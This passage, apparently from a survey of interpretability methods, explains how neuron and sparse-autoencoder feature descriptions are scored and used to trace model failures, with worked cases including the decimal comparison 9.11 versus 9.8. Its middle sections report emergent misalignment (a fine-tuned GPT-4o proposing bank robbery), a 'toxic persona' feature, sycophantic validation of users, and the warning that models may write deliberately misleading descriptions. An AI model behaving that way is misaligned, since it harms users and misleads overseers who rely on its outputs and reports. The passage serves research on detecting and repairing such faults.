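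clarity = |2p − 1|

so a description that makes no difference (p = 0.5) scores zero. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. A language model rates excerpts from across the activation range for whether they express the concept, and the calculation leaves out the doubtful ones. Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations are exclusive to the concept. Faithfulness measures the component's effect on what the model writes. The researchers steer the component to several strengths and record the share of outputs that express the concept each time. With R₀ for the share when the component is at zero and R for the highest share at any strength,

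faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if steering produced no increase. If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.2.

One feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the examples contained the word, but clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts writes about clothing. The component is fine, but the description needs more detail. Another feature's description captured its main concept, but purity was low because the feature also responded strongly to other things. Puri and colleagues call this feature clearly polysemantic.

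Low purity can also mean that the description is too narrow. If the neuron for pets were described as "dogs", strong activations on cats would lower its purity. A researcher can check for this by looking at what the description leaves out, widening it and testing again. If no sensible phrase covers the strong activations, the component is probably polysemantic or noisy.

With these measures, Puri and colleagues found that the simulation score Choi and colleagues had used to select descriptions was a poor guide. The top tenth of Llama neurons by that score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average, and worse purity. They also compared neurons and SAE features in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. Features were more coherent than neurons, with higher purity (0.69 against 0.61), but harder to describe exactly, with lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). An SAE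 with four times as many features had even lower clarity, at 0.46. Faithfulness was low for both features (0.16) and neurons (0.01), although the measure misses components that suppress a concept.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put people back into the process. Their system shows an expert a feature's examples, three descriptions from different explainers and three scores for each description. The expert first compares similar features, then judges whether the descriptions are adequate, and finally looks for the cause of any failure. Every feature ends up in one of five categories:

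| Category | What the expert finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The descriptions match the pattern in the examples | Keep the feature |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions leave out a shared word form, such as a prefix | Ask the explainer again, with a more specific prompt |
| Missed context | The descriptions leave out a shared topic, field or tone | Ask the explainer again, with a more specific prompt |
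| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Drop the feature or retrain the SAE |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary point | Treat the two together or retrain the SAE |

Inspecting one feature at a time cannot reveal incoherent splitting. In one case, a feature activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description was accurate, but ablating the first feature to remove the model's response to the prefix would have left its response to "state" intact.

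Three experts used the system to categorize all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Each spent about two hours labelling features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Depending on the expert, 45–51% of the features were categorized as well-explained and 43–46% as noisy activation. Missed syntax and missed context together made up less than 9% for each expert. Better explainers would therefore have fixed few of the failures in this SAE. Some of the features under noisy activation may be polysemantic, since the system has no separate category for polysemantic features.

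These percentages are rough, because each expert assigned final categories by hand to only 85–106 features. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set that one of them made with a language model's help. Averaged over the five categories, F1 was 0.60–0.65 for the experts' own labels and only 0.23–0.29 for the classifier's. The set contained many deliberately difficult cases, which lowers both figures. A more useful finding for debugging is that automatic scores, when used in place of the experts, identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts' sessions identified 67–87%.

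The order in which the experts saw the evidence also mattered. One read the descriptions before the examples and later had to reverse three judgments, which did not happen to the two who studied the examples first. Kim and colleagues also warn that language models can write deliberately misleading descriptions, so a model's own approval of a description is weak evidence that the description is accurate.

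### Features for "reasoning"

Descriptions of abstract behaviour need especially strict tests, because the behaviour usually comes with characteristic words. Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by selecting those that are much more active on text in which a model works through a problem than on ordinary text. But reasoning text is full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects only those words would also be selected.

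Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the top 100 candidate reasoning features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words and short phrases that activated it most into unrelated text. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the candidates became significantly more active. These figures include weak effects and use whichever of several ways of inserting the words worked best for each feature. In the 14 main combinations, 23–66% of candidates showed a large effect.

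Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 features that didn't respond to inserted words. Gemini proposed what a feature might be detecting, then wrote text that had this pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the feature's top examples, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half the feature's highest activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase did if it produced less than 5%. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given".

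Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training encourages features to track cues such as the word "wait" rather than the reasoning around them. Training penalises an SAE for activating features, which favours patterns it can represent with little activation. The word "wait" looks much the same every time, while the reasoning around it varies in many ways at once. In their simplified mathematical model, the SAE keeps the constant cue but retains exponentially less of the varying part as the number of ways it can vary grows.

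The insertion test is stronger evidence than the finding that none of the 248 features qualified, since few descriptions would survive ten rounds of a capable model searching for exceptions. The study also didn't rule out that a model could spread reasoning over many features. If inserting a few words into unrelated text is enough to activate a "reasoning" feature, the feature's description should name those words.

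### Checks before acting on a description

Running every check on every component would be impractical, but a search usually leaves only a few components to check. The first check below should come before reading the description. The last one tests the component's role in the failure, which even an accurate description can't establish.

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Look for a pattern in examples from the whole activation range, taken from text like that on which the model fails | With no pattern, the component is noisy or polysemantic. If the pattern differs from the description, the description may hold only for the text behind it |
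| Write new text that fits the description and measure the activation | The description is too broad or wrong |
| Take a random sample of the component's activations and count how many the description covers | The description is too narrow, or the component has other meanings that need their own descriptions |
| Insert the component's most activating words into unrelated text, and paraphrase its exemplars without them | The component detects those words and not the broader concept |
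| Score the description again after swapping it for another component's | If the score hardly falls, the scoring test is faulty and the original score is no evidence either way |
| Compare the component with others that have similar directions or descriptions | Another component handles part of the concept, so editing only one will leave that part in place |
| Change the component's activation on the input that went wrong | If the output stays the same, the component alone doesn't account for the failure, however accurate its description |

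## Using descriptions to find suspects for a failure

People who have seen a model go wrong usually rank its components by some measure, then read descriptions only for those near the top. If they haven't seen it go wrong, they search the descriptions for something that shouldn't be there.

### Searching before anyone has seen a failure

No failure prompted the face audit in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which found 142 face neurons in networks trained on blurred pictures and 213 in networks trained on ordinary ones. Hernandez and colleagues searched MILAN's descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". A matching word is weak evidence, since "head" could refer to a dog's head, so they also looked at each matching neuron's exemplars, using only unblurred pictures. Some neurons seemed to prefer women's or Asian faces, which they could notice only by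 looking more closely at the neurons, because none of the five keywords refers to sex or ethnicity.

Both totals depend on MILAN's wording, so a face neuron that it described as "people" would be missing from them. If MILAN also recognised face neurons less reliably in the networks trained on blurred pictures, part of the difference would come from MILAN and not from the blurring. The audit didn't ablate these neurons to test whether the networks use them to classify pictures. That omission may not matter for a privacy audit, where the existence of face neurons is already the problem, but it matters a great deal for debugging.

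Keyword searches also return long lists. In the experiment with names printed in the corners of pictures, a search for "text", "word" and "letter" matched 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. An auditing agent (a language model given tools and instructed to find out what is wrong with another model) can get through such a list faster than a person, but neither can tell from the descriptions alone which of the 300 neurons matter.

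### Ranking by activation

The simplest way to rank components as suspects is to compare each one's activation on inputs the model got wrong with its activation on inputs it got right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small, using 300 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. Of the 24,576 SAE features checked at one layer, the one that differed most had an average activation of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. Neuronpedia describes it as responding to references to cryptographic keys.

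In 45 of the sentences, the object given was "the keys". The description suggested that this word might have activated the concept of encryption, which then interfered with the model's tracking of who gave what to whom. The model did fail on 42 of these sentences, compared with 19 of the other 255.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi believed this explanation until they tested it by ablating the feature. If the feature caused the failures, the model should have answered more of the 45 sentences correctly, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two. They also generated four more sets of 300 sentences. The model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" sentences in each set, but a different feature ranked first each time. The original feature may be a side effect of reading the word "keys", or one of several features that together cause the failures, or the failures may originate in an earlier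 layer.

The description correctly drew attention to a problem with the word "keys", but sorting the failures by object would have revealed it without an SAE. The features weren't needed to predict failures either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher risk estimate than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5. The 100 best features scored 0.927, and the layer's 768 raw activations scored 0.929.

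More data of the same kind might not have identified the cause. Suppose two features always have equal activations, and the output rises in step with both. The output could depend only on the first feature, only on the second, or equally on both. All three possibilities fit the data equally well, but ablating the first feature would remove all, none or half of the effect, respectively. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* If an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never varied across the observed prompts, no statistic computed from those activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

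### Comparing two models

When a fault appears after fine-tuning, the model before fine-tuning is a natural comparison. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses this comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it malicious in others. One example is a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to get money, it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

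Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible in an SAE with 2.1 million of them:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
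3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tried each of the 40 at a range of strengths, used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.
5. They described these ten by reading exemplars from web text and chat logs, with OpenAI's o3 model as the explainer for some of the work.

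The feature with the strongest effect had ranked tenth in step 2. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona", and OpenAI's summary calls it the "misaligned persona". Its exemplars in web text are mostly quotations from morally questionable people, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in a story. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Steering the fine-tuned models away from the toxic persona reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this almost completely eliminated the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

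The name "toxic persona" has more support than most descriptions. Besides the web exemplars, Wang and colleagues looked at chat exemplars, which were mainly offensive passages and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The feature's activation distinguished jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering with the feature made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. The feature's output words, the vocabulary tokens whose vectors align best with its direction, included words about killing and attacks.

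Wang and colleagues chose the ten features without using their descriptions, but the descriptions suggested an explanation. GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from web text, and a model predicts bad advice better when it imitates a bad character. Fine-tuning on bad advice would therefore strengthen the whole character, including behaviour absent from the fine-tuning data. If so, steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona should make it better at predicting the incorrect advice. Wang and colleagues found that steering improved its predictions on every dataset of incorrect advice and worsened them on nearly all the datasets of correct advice.

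Descriptions would matter more if nobody knew about the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone reading the top hundred descriptions would have seen all four, and "toxic speech" would probably have stood out. But the researchers already knew which features they were looking for, and two of the ten were not in the top 1,000. The researchers also call the case relatively straightforward, because the fine-tuning was short and narrow and the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce and grade.

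The activation of the toxic persona feature was useful as an early warning. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas the model began to give misaligned answers only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code. Further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to about zero, and this repair didn't require the feature.

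Ranking by increases leaves out features whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features that had decreased most. The feature that fell most has exemplars of instructional, explanatory text. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and OpenAI named it the "assistant persona". Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model, and harmed coherence less than restoring any of the other features that brought back good behaviour. The fine-tuning had therefore weakened the model's default character as well as strengthening a bad one.

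### Attribution

Comparing models requires a closely related model without the fault, and a feature can be more active in the faulty model without causing the fault. Attribution avoids both problems by estimating how much each component of a single model contributed to a particular output.

Let F be a score for the output, such as the log-probability of an answer. Let a be a component's activation and b the value it would have after ablation, either zero or its average. The component's contribution is F(a) − F(b), the amount by which ablating it would lower the score. Measuring this directly requires running the model again for every component. But if F is close to a straight line between b and a, its slope at a is enough:

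F(a) − F(b) ≈ (a − b) · F′(a)

With b = 0, this is the activation times the slope, or gradient. A single backward pass, the calculation used to find gradients in training, gives the gradient for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the same approximation to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value with its value from a different prompt. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, instead of one forward pass per connection.

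Suppose a medical model recommends antibiotics to the patient with a cough who has just taken a long flight. The score is the log-probability of "antibiotics", and the numbers are invented:

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Lung infections | 2.0 | 0.30 | **0.60** |
| Patient asks for antibiotics | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Ranking by attribution puts the lung infections feature first, because it is both active and influential. Its attribution is 0.60, so ablating it should cut the probability of "antibiotics" to about 55% of its current value (e^−0.6 ≈ 0.55). Ranking by activation would put air travel first, although it hardly affects the answer, and ranking by gradient would put the patient's request first, although this patient made no request.

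The estimate fails when F is curved. Suppose the score is an S-shaped function, F(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), and the activation is 4. Ablating the component would lower the score from 0.98 to 0.50, a drop of 0.48. But the curve is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of about 0.018, so the attribution is only 0.07. A strong cause can therefore look weak because the model is already confident. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between b and a. Using 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 gives an attribution of 0.48, but takes more computation.

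Guo and colleagues compared such estimates with real ablations. Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers had selected 39 features for this type of prompt, using a statistic based on how activations vary with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradients closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but it fits the broader pattern. Across four model-SAE pairs, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the score in 91–97% of the cases where it had any effect. A regression on the activations was right in 17–35% of those cases. Some of its misses are probably predictions of no change, made because it used only the last token's activations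 and the feature was active earlier.

### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

Attribution on a bad answer also picks out features that would have contributed to any answer, such as those for English grammar. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, dealt with this by comparing bad answers with good ones. They used models that sometimes answer a prompt well and sometimes badly. For a feature with direction d, they computed

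δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

at each token of the prompt. Here a is the layer's activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the answer. The minus sign makes δ positive when the feature made the answer more likely. They averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted its value for the good answer from its value for the bad one, and averaged the differences over many pairs of answers.

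For example, suppose (a − ā) · d is 2 for some feature. If g · d is −0.30 for the bad answer and −0.05 for the good one, the attributions are 0.6 and 0.1, and the difference is 0.5. A grammar feature whose g · d is −0.30 for both answers has a difference of zero. Only the gradient differs between the answers. Both follow the same prompt, so the feature's activations on the prompt are identical and comparing them would not have identified the feature.

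Their first model had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of answers and took the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. Many had output words that fit the problem, including "murdering", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "satan". To test each feature, they steered the misaligned model away from it, steered a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. They did the same for the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the models' behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

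The second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, attribution again did better than comparing the two models' activations. Steering shows what a feature can do, not necessarily what it did in the original answers. Steering the faulty model away from a feature comes closer to showing what it did, but can push the feature well outside its normal range. Ablating the features on the original prompts would have been a more direct test.

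The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, more than any other feature tested. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried to describe the feature, the result depended on which evidence they used. The output words included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". GPT-5 described the exemplars as long-form political argument and emotionally charged public commentary, and described text from a model steered with the feature as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". They settled on "provocative".

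All three descriptions may be accurate, since exemplars show what activates a feature, while output words and steered text show what it leads the model to write. But most collections of descriptions are based on exemplars, and someone searching one to learn why a model flatters its users would probably skip a feature described as political argument. Here the ranking identified the feature before it was described. It seems wise to include output words and steered text as well as exemplars when searching for an explanation of a model's behaviour.

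### When the top of the ranking is an accident

Even ranking features by the effect of ablating them can put the wrong ones on top. Some models have massive activations, a few enormous values that make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on such a model from different random starting points each rebuild the dominant direction from a different set of features. These features partly cancel each other out, so ablating one disrupts the cancellation and harms the model's predictions.

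In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most harm had no match in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. In two Gemma models with a less dominant direction, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match. This ranking measured harm to the model's predictions in general. Ranking features by the difference in their attribution between a good and a bad answer may be less vulnerable, because effects common to both answers cancel.

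*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* addresses the problem by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the output afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of top features with a match to between 73% and 99.5%. Excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking works about as well and doesn't require a new SAE.

### Predicting and explaining failures as they happen

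Some researchers use features to warn that a model is about to fail, or to explain a failure to the model's users. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trained a small network to predict from SAE features whether an answer from CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written labels, was wrong. The network reached an AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 0.81 on ImageNet, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a version that used raw activations. Features helped, unlike in the GPT-2 study, but most of the gain came from training the SAE itself to predict failures. Without that step, the scores were 0.82 and 0.70.

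*FailSAE* used no written descriptions. It counted a feature as class-specific if most of the ten pictures that activated it most strongly belonged to one class. Of the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified pictures, 703 were class-specific, compared with 586 for ordinary misclassified pictures. CLIP therefore seems to pick up fewer distinctive cues in the pictures it gets wrong. Descriptions could help people identify which cue was missing from a particular picture, but many of these features might be hard to describe. When people inspected the 5% of features with the highest average activations, only 25.5% had top pictures with a consistent class.

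In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, about half of which succeeded. SAE features predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for raw activations. They then took the 30 attempts that most activated each feature. For one feature, 29 of the 30 were failures, and the robot often hovered almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move.

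A vision-language model wrote descriptions of the moments when such features became active, for example "gripper hovers close to the moka pot handle without moving the pot". The failure predictions did not use these descriptions. On new clips, the descriptions predicted the features' activity with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. One scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Some of these features may simply recognise a difficult task. Several of the failure descriptions mention moka pots, and the robot succeeded only 12% of the time at putting two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that recognised this task would predict failure quite well.

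Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) relied more on descriptions in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They started with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was nearly always true when the feature was active, and they retested the names on new attempts. For 12 of 14 movements, holding the named OpenVLA feature at a high value made the arm move the named way in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In another robot model, π0.5, the feature named for movement in one direction pushed the arm in the opposite direction, even though the name correctly described when the feature was active.

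An alarm monitors how often the named features are active and computes a weighted sum of these measurements. Because the sum is linear, the rise in risk splits exactly into contributions:

contribution = weight × (current value − usual value in successful attempts)

This method attributes failures without approximation. In one failed attempt, "gripper closing next" was active while "gripper near bowl" was not, so the system could report that the robot had decided to close its gripper too early. A person watching the robot could not have told this apart from misjudging the bowl's position.

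The names determine which features the alarm monitors, but the alarm uses only those features' activity. On π0.5 its AUROC was 0.991, against 0.988 for an alarm based on all the raw activations, and it raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts instead of 6%. The explanation does need the names, and its results were weaker. A language model turned the contributions into a short note, which gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which didn't cover enough stages of each task to distinguish the types.

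### What the search misses

Features don't capture everything a model computes, and whatever they miss has no description to rank. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* appear to account for 99.96% of the variation in activations, but nearly all of that variation lies along one dominant direction, and the SAEs miss 33% of the variation in other directions. Some features have descriptions too vague to attract attention. One of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment is described only as a "mixed-genre textual corpus".

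Even a specific description can name something nobody would think to search for. Of the ten features that best restored good behaviour in OpenAI's follow-up, one responds to sad news and another to legal and financial jargon. Ranking can find such features because it doesn't depend on their descriptions, but it requires a known failure.

Searching and ranking are both harder when the cause of a failure is spread over many components. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general, which may be what the model uses. The arbitrary splits that Kim and colleagues found, such as "state" having a separate feature from other words starting with "sta", cause the same problem.

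Splitting a cause in this way can keep it from ranking high. If a concept contributes 1.0 to a wrong answer through 20 features, each has an attribution of about 0.05 and ranks below an unrelated feature with 0.1. Ablating any one of the 20 would change little, which may be what happened with GPT-2's "keys" feature. Adding the attributions of features with similar descriptions would move the concept to the top. Descriptions help here because features with related meanings don't always have similar directions. Transluce's Monitor automatically groups suspicious neurons by their descriptions.

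A group of suspects is harder to test than a single one because attribution becomes less accurate as an edit grows. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the advantage of its fast, gradient-based predictions shrank as more features were ablated. At 16 features, the advantage disappeared on a pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The paper recommends using a slower calculation when ablating many features at once.

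## A worked case: why a language model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Transluce released Monitor, its interface for inspecting and changing a model's neurons, in October 2024. *Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the report describing it, includes an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. This is a small model from 2024, and the mistake is no longer typical. The software vendor 16x Eval reports that even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer correctly, because they interpret the question as arithmetic. The case is still useful because it shows the method from a wrong answer to a measured repair, and because other researchers have since studied the same error in the same model.

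### From the wrong answer to 500 neurons

Monitor uses the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues generated for the whole model. When a user enters a question, it lists the most active neurons with their descriptions. The list is long, so Monitor also sorts it into groups. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, set out the steps:

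1. GPT-4o-mini shortens each neuron's description.
2. A second model turns each shortened description into a vector. Descriptions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. An algorithm starts with every description in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average distance between their members, and merging stops when no two groups are closer than 0.6.
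4. GPT-4o-mini reads the descriptions in each group, writes a title for the group and rates how similar its members are.

The threshold is fairly loose. If distance is one minus cosine similarity, as is usual, two groups can merge when their average similarity is only 0.4 (identical directions score 1). A neuron for religious language and one for chapter-and-verse numbers could therefore share a title, although only the second is obviously connected to decimals. Dasdan and colleagues also point out that nobody tests the titles against the neurons' activations.

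For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the groups included one about the September 11 attacks, which Americans write as 9/11, and one about gravity, which accelerates objects near the Earth's surface at about 9.8 metres per second squared. When Meng and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution to the wrong answer instead of by activation, a group about Bible verses appeared. This suggested that the model may have put 9.11 higher because it treated the numbers as verses, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The association with dates could explain the error in the same way, but the association with gravity could not.

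A group can appear just because the prompt brings its subject to mind. Dasdan and colleagues saw this when they used Monitor on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When they varied the device that diverts the trolley, some of the most active neurons had descriptions that mentioned the device. They did not edit any neurons, and they say they can't tell from their results whether these neurons influenced the model's verdicts.

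Meng and colleagues edited the model by ablating the 500 neurons whose descriptions best matched the phrase "Bible verses", about 0.1% of the model's neurons. They found these neurons with Monitor, which can search all the descriptions by meaning and so can return neurons that were not on the original list. A search for the 500 best matches returns 500 neurons whatever the phrase, so some of them may have little to do with the Bible.

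### The test on 1,280 comparisons

After the edit, the model answered the original question correctly. One corrected answer is weak evidence, so Meng and colleagues tested the edit on 1,280 comparisons of decimals:

| Neurons ablated | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 54–57% |
| The 500 best matches for "Bible verses" | 76% |
| The combined set of suspects | 77% or 79% |

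Their report gives both figures for the combined set. Whichever is right, the Bible-verse neurons account for most of the improvement. Guessing would score about 50%, so the unedited model did little better than chance. The edit cut its error rate from 45% to 24%. With 1,280 questions, an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The differences among the random ablations are therefore about as large as chance would produce, but the 21-point gain is far larger.

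Ablating some of the other suspected neurons, such as those about climbing, made no difference to the answers. Climbing was as plausible an explanation as the Bible, because American climbers grade routes on a scale where 5.11 is harder than 5.8. Nobody could have told from the descriptions alone that the Bible neurons affected the answers and the climbing neurons didn't.

The test has two weaknesses. Meng and colleagues identified the suspect neurons on the same examples they used for scoring, so the gain could be smaller on other decimals or other wordings of the question. Randomly chosen neurons are also a weak control, because most neurons contribute little to any one answer, and ablating 500 of them at random is close to not editing the model. A fairer control would use neurons that are as active on these questions as the Bible-verse neurons are.

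The only report of the procedure working on a different error is an anecdote in a reader's comment under the letter that announced Transluce. The reader asked Llama how many times the letter R occurs in "berry", and the model answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer. The reader did not mention trying other words or suppressing other neurons.

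### Why the edit might have worked

The most obvious explanation is that the model read the decimals as Bible verses, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge two others. Too many concepts may have been active at once and interfered with the arithmetic, in which case removing any large group of them might have helped. Or the neurons may be polysemantic, with a second role in handling numbers that is unrelated to the Bible.

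Polysemantic neurons are a serious possibility here because Transluce's descriptions cover only each neuron's strongest activations. A neuron could respond most strongly to Bible verses and more weakly to any number with a separator in the middle. Its description would cover only the verses, even if the weaker response caused the error.

Research on how models handle numbers suggests what such a second role might be. The model could be treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, and so ranking .11 above .8 because 11 is greater than 8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer in which another model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives this reasoning for 9.11 and 9.8. What a model writes doesn't always show how it reached its answer, but the example shows that a model can make the mistake without mentioning verses or dates. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*,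 blames the mistake on how models divide text into tokens. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so the model receives the "11" in 9.11 and the "8" in 9.8 as one token each.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied how the slightly older Llama 3 8B handles such tokens. They used probes, which are small models trained to predict a piece of information from activations. The probes recovered every digit of a whole number 91% of the time, but a probe for the number's overall value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model therefore seems to store 375 as a 3, a 7 and a 5. When Levy and Geva altered one stored digit, the model wrote the exact number they intended in 10–15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected from a random replacement.

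Storing digits this way could cause trouble with decimals, because the 8 in 9.8 has to line up with the first digit of .11, not the last as it would if 8 and 11 were whole numbers. This is an inference, since Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers.

Two other results fit the idea that the model can compare numbers but sometimes misreads them. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly picked the larger of two four-digit whole numbers 98.1% of the time. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked models which of two concentrations was closer to a target. If the target is 785 and the options are 791 and 685, the right choice is 791, but a model that goes by shared digits will choose 685. All the models made some such errors, and the Llama-3.1 models made substantially more than the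 rest.

The whole-number explanation doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce's, because a model learns from Bible verses, dates and software versions to treat the part after the separator as a whole number. The disagreement is about whether the Bible itself plays any part, or whether the ablated neurons represent a more general habit that is also useful for Bible verses.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

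If the problem is too many active concepts, ablating equally active neurons about unrelated subjects should raise accuracy about as much as ablating the Bible-verse neurons. The climbing result suggests that it wouldn't, but the climbing neurons may have been less active.

One could test whether the Bible matters by using pairs that cannot be Bible references, such as 412.8 and 412.11, since no book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters. If the model is confusing decimals with verses, it should make fewer mistakes on these pairs, and ablating the Bible-verse neurons should help less. If the ablation helps just as much, the neurons do something with decimals that their descriptions leave out.

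It would also help to score pairs where verse order and decimal order conflict, such as 9.8 and 9.11, separately from pairs where they agree, such as 9.2 and 9.35. When the orders agree, reading the numbers as verses still gives the right answer, so the ablation should leave accuracy unchanged. If accuracy on these pairs fell, the edit might only have made the model pick the number with fewer digits, which would correct its answer for 9.8 and 9.11 without making it better at comparing decimals.

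A probe could show at what stage the error arises. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on pairs written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, although probes could read the correct comparison from their activations much more accurately. If a probe could also read the correct comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 before the edit, the model would already have computed the right answer, and the Bible-verse neurons would be interfering with the use of that answer.

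### A different repair of the same error

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) repaired the error in the same model without using descriptions, and found that the answer depended on the question's format. The model was always wrong when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, nearly always wrong in the standard chat format, and always right when only the word "Answer:" followed the question. All three formats contained the same numbers, so an association between 9.11 and the Bible can't be the whole explanation.

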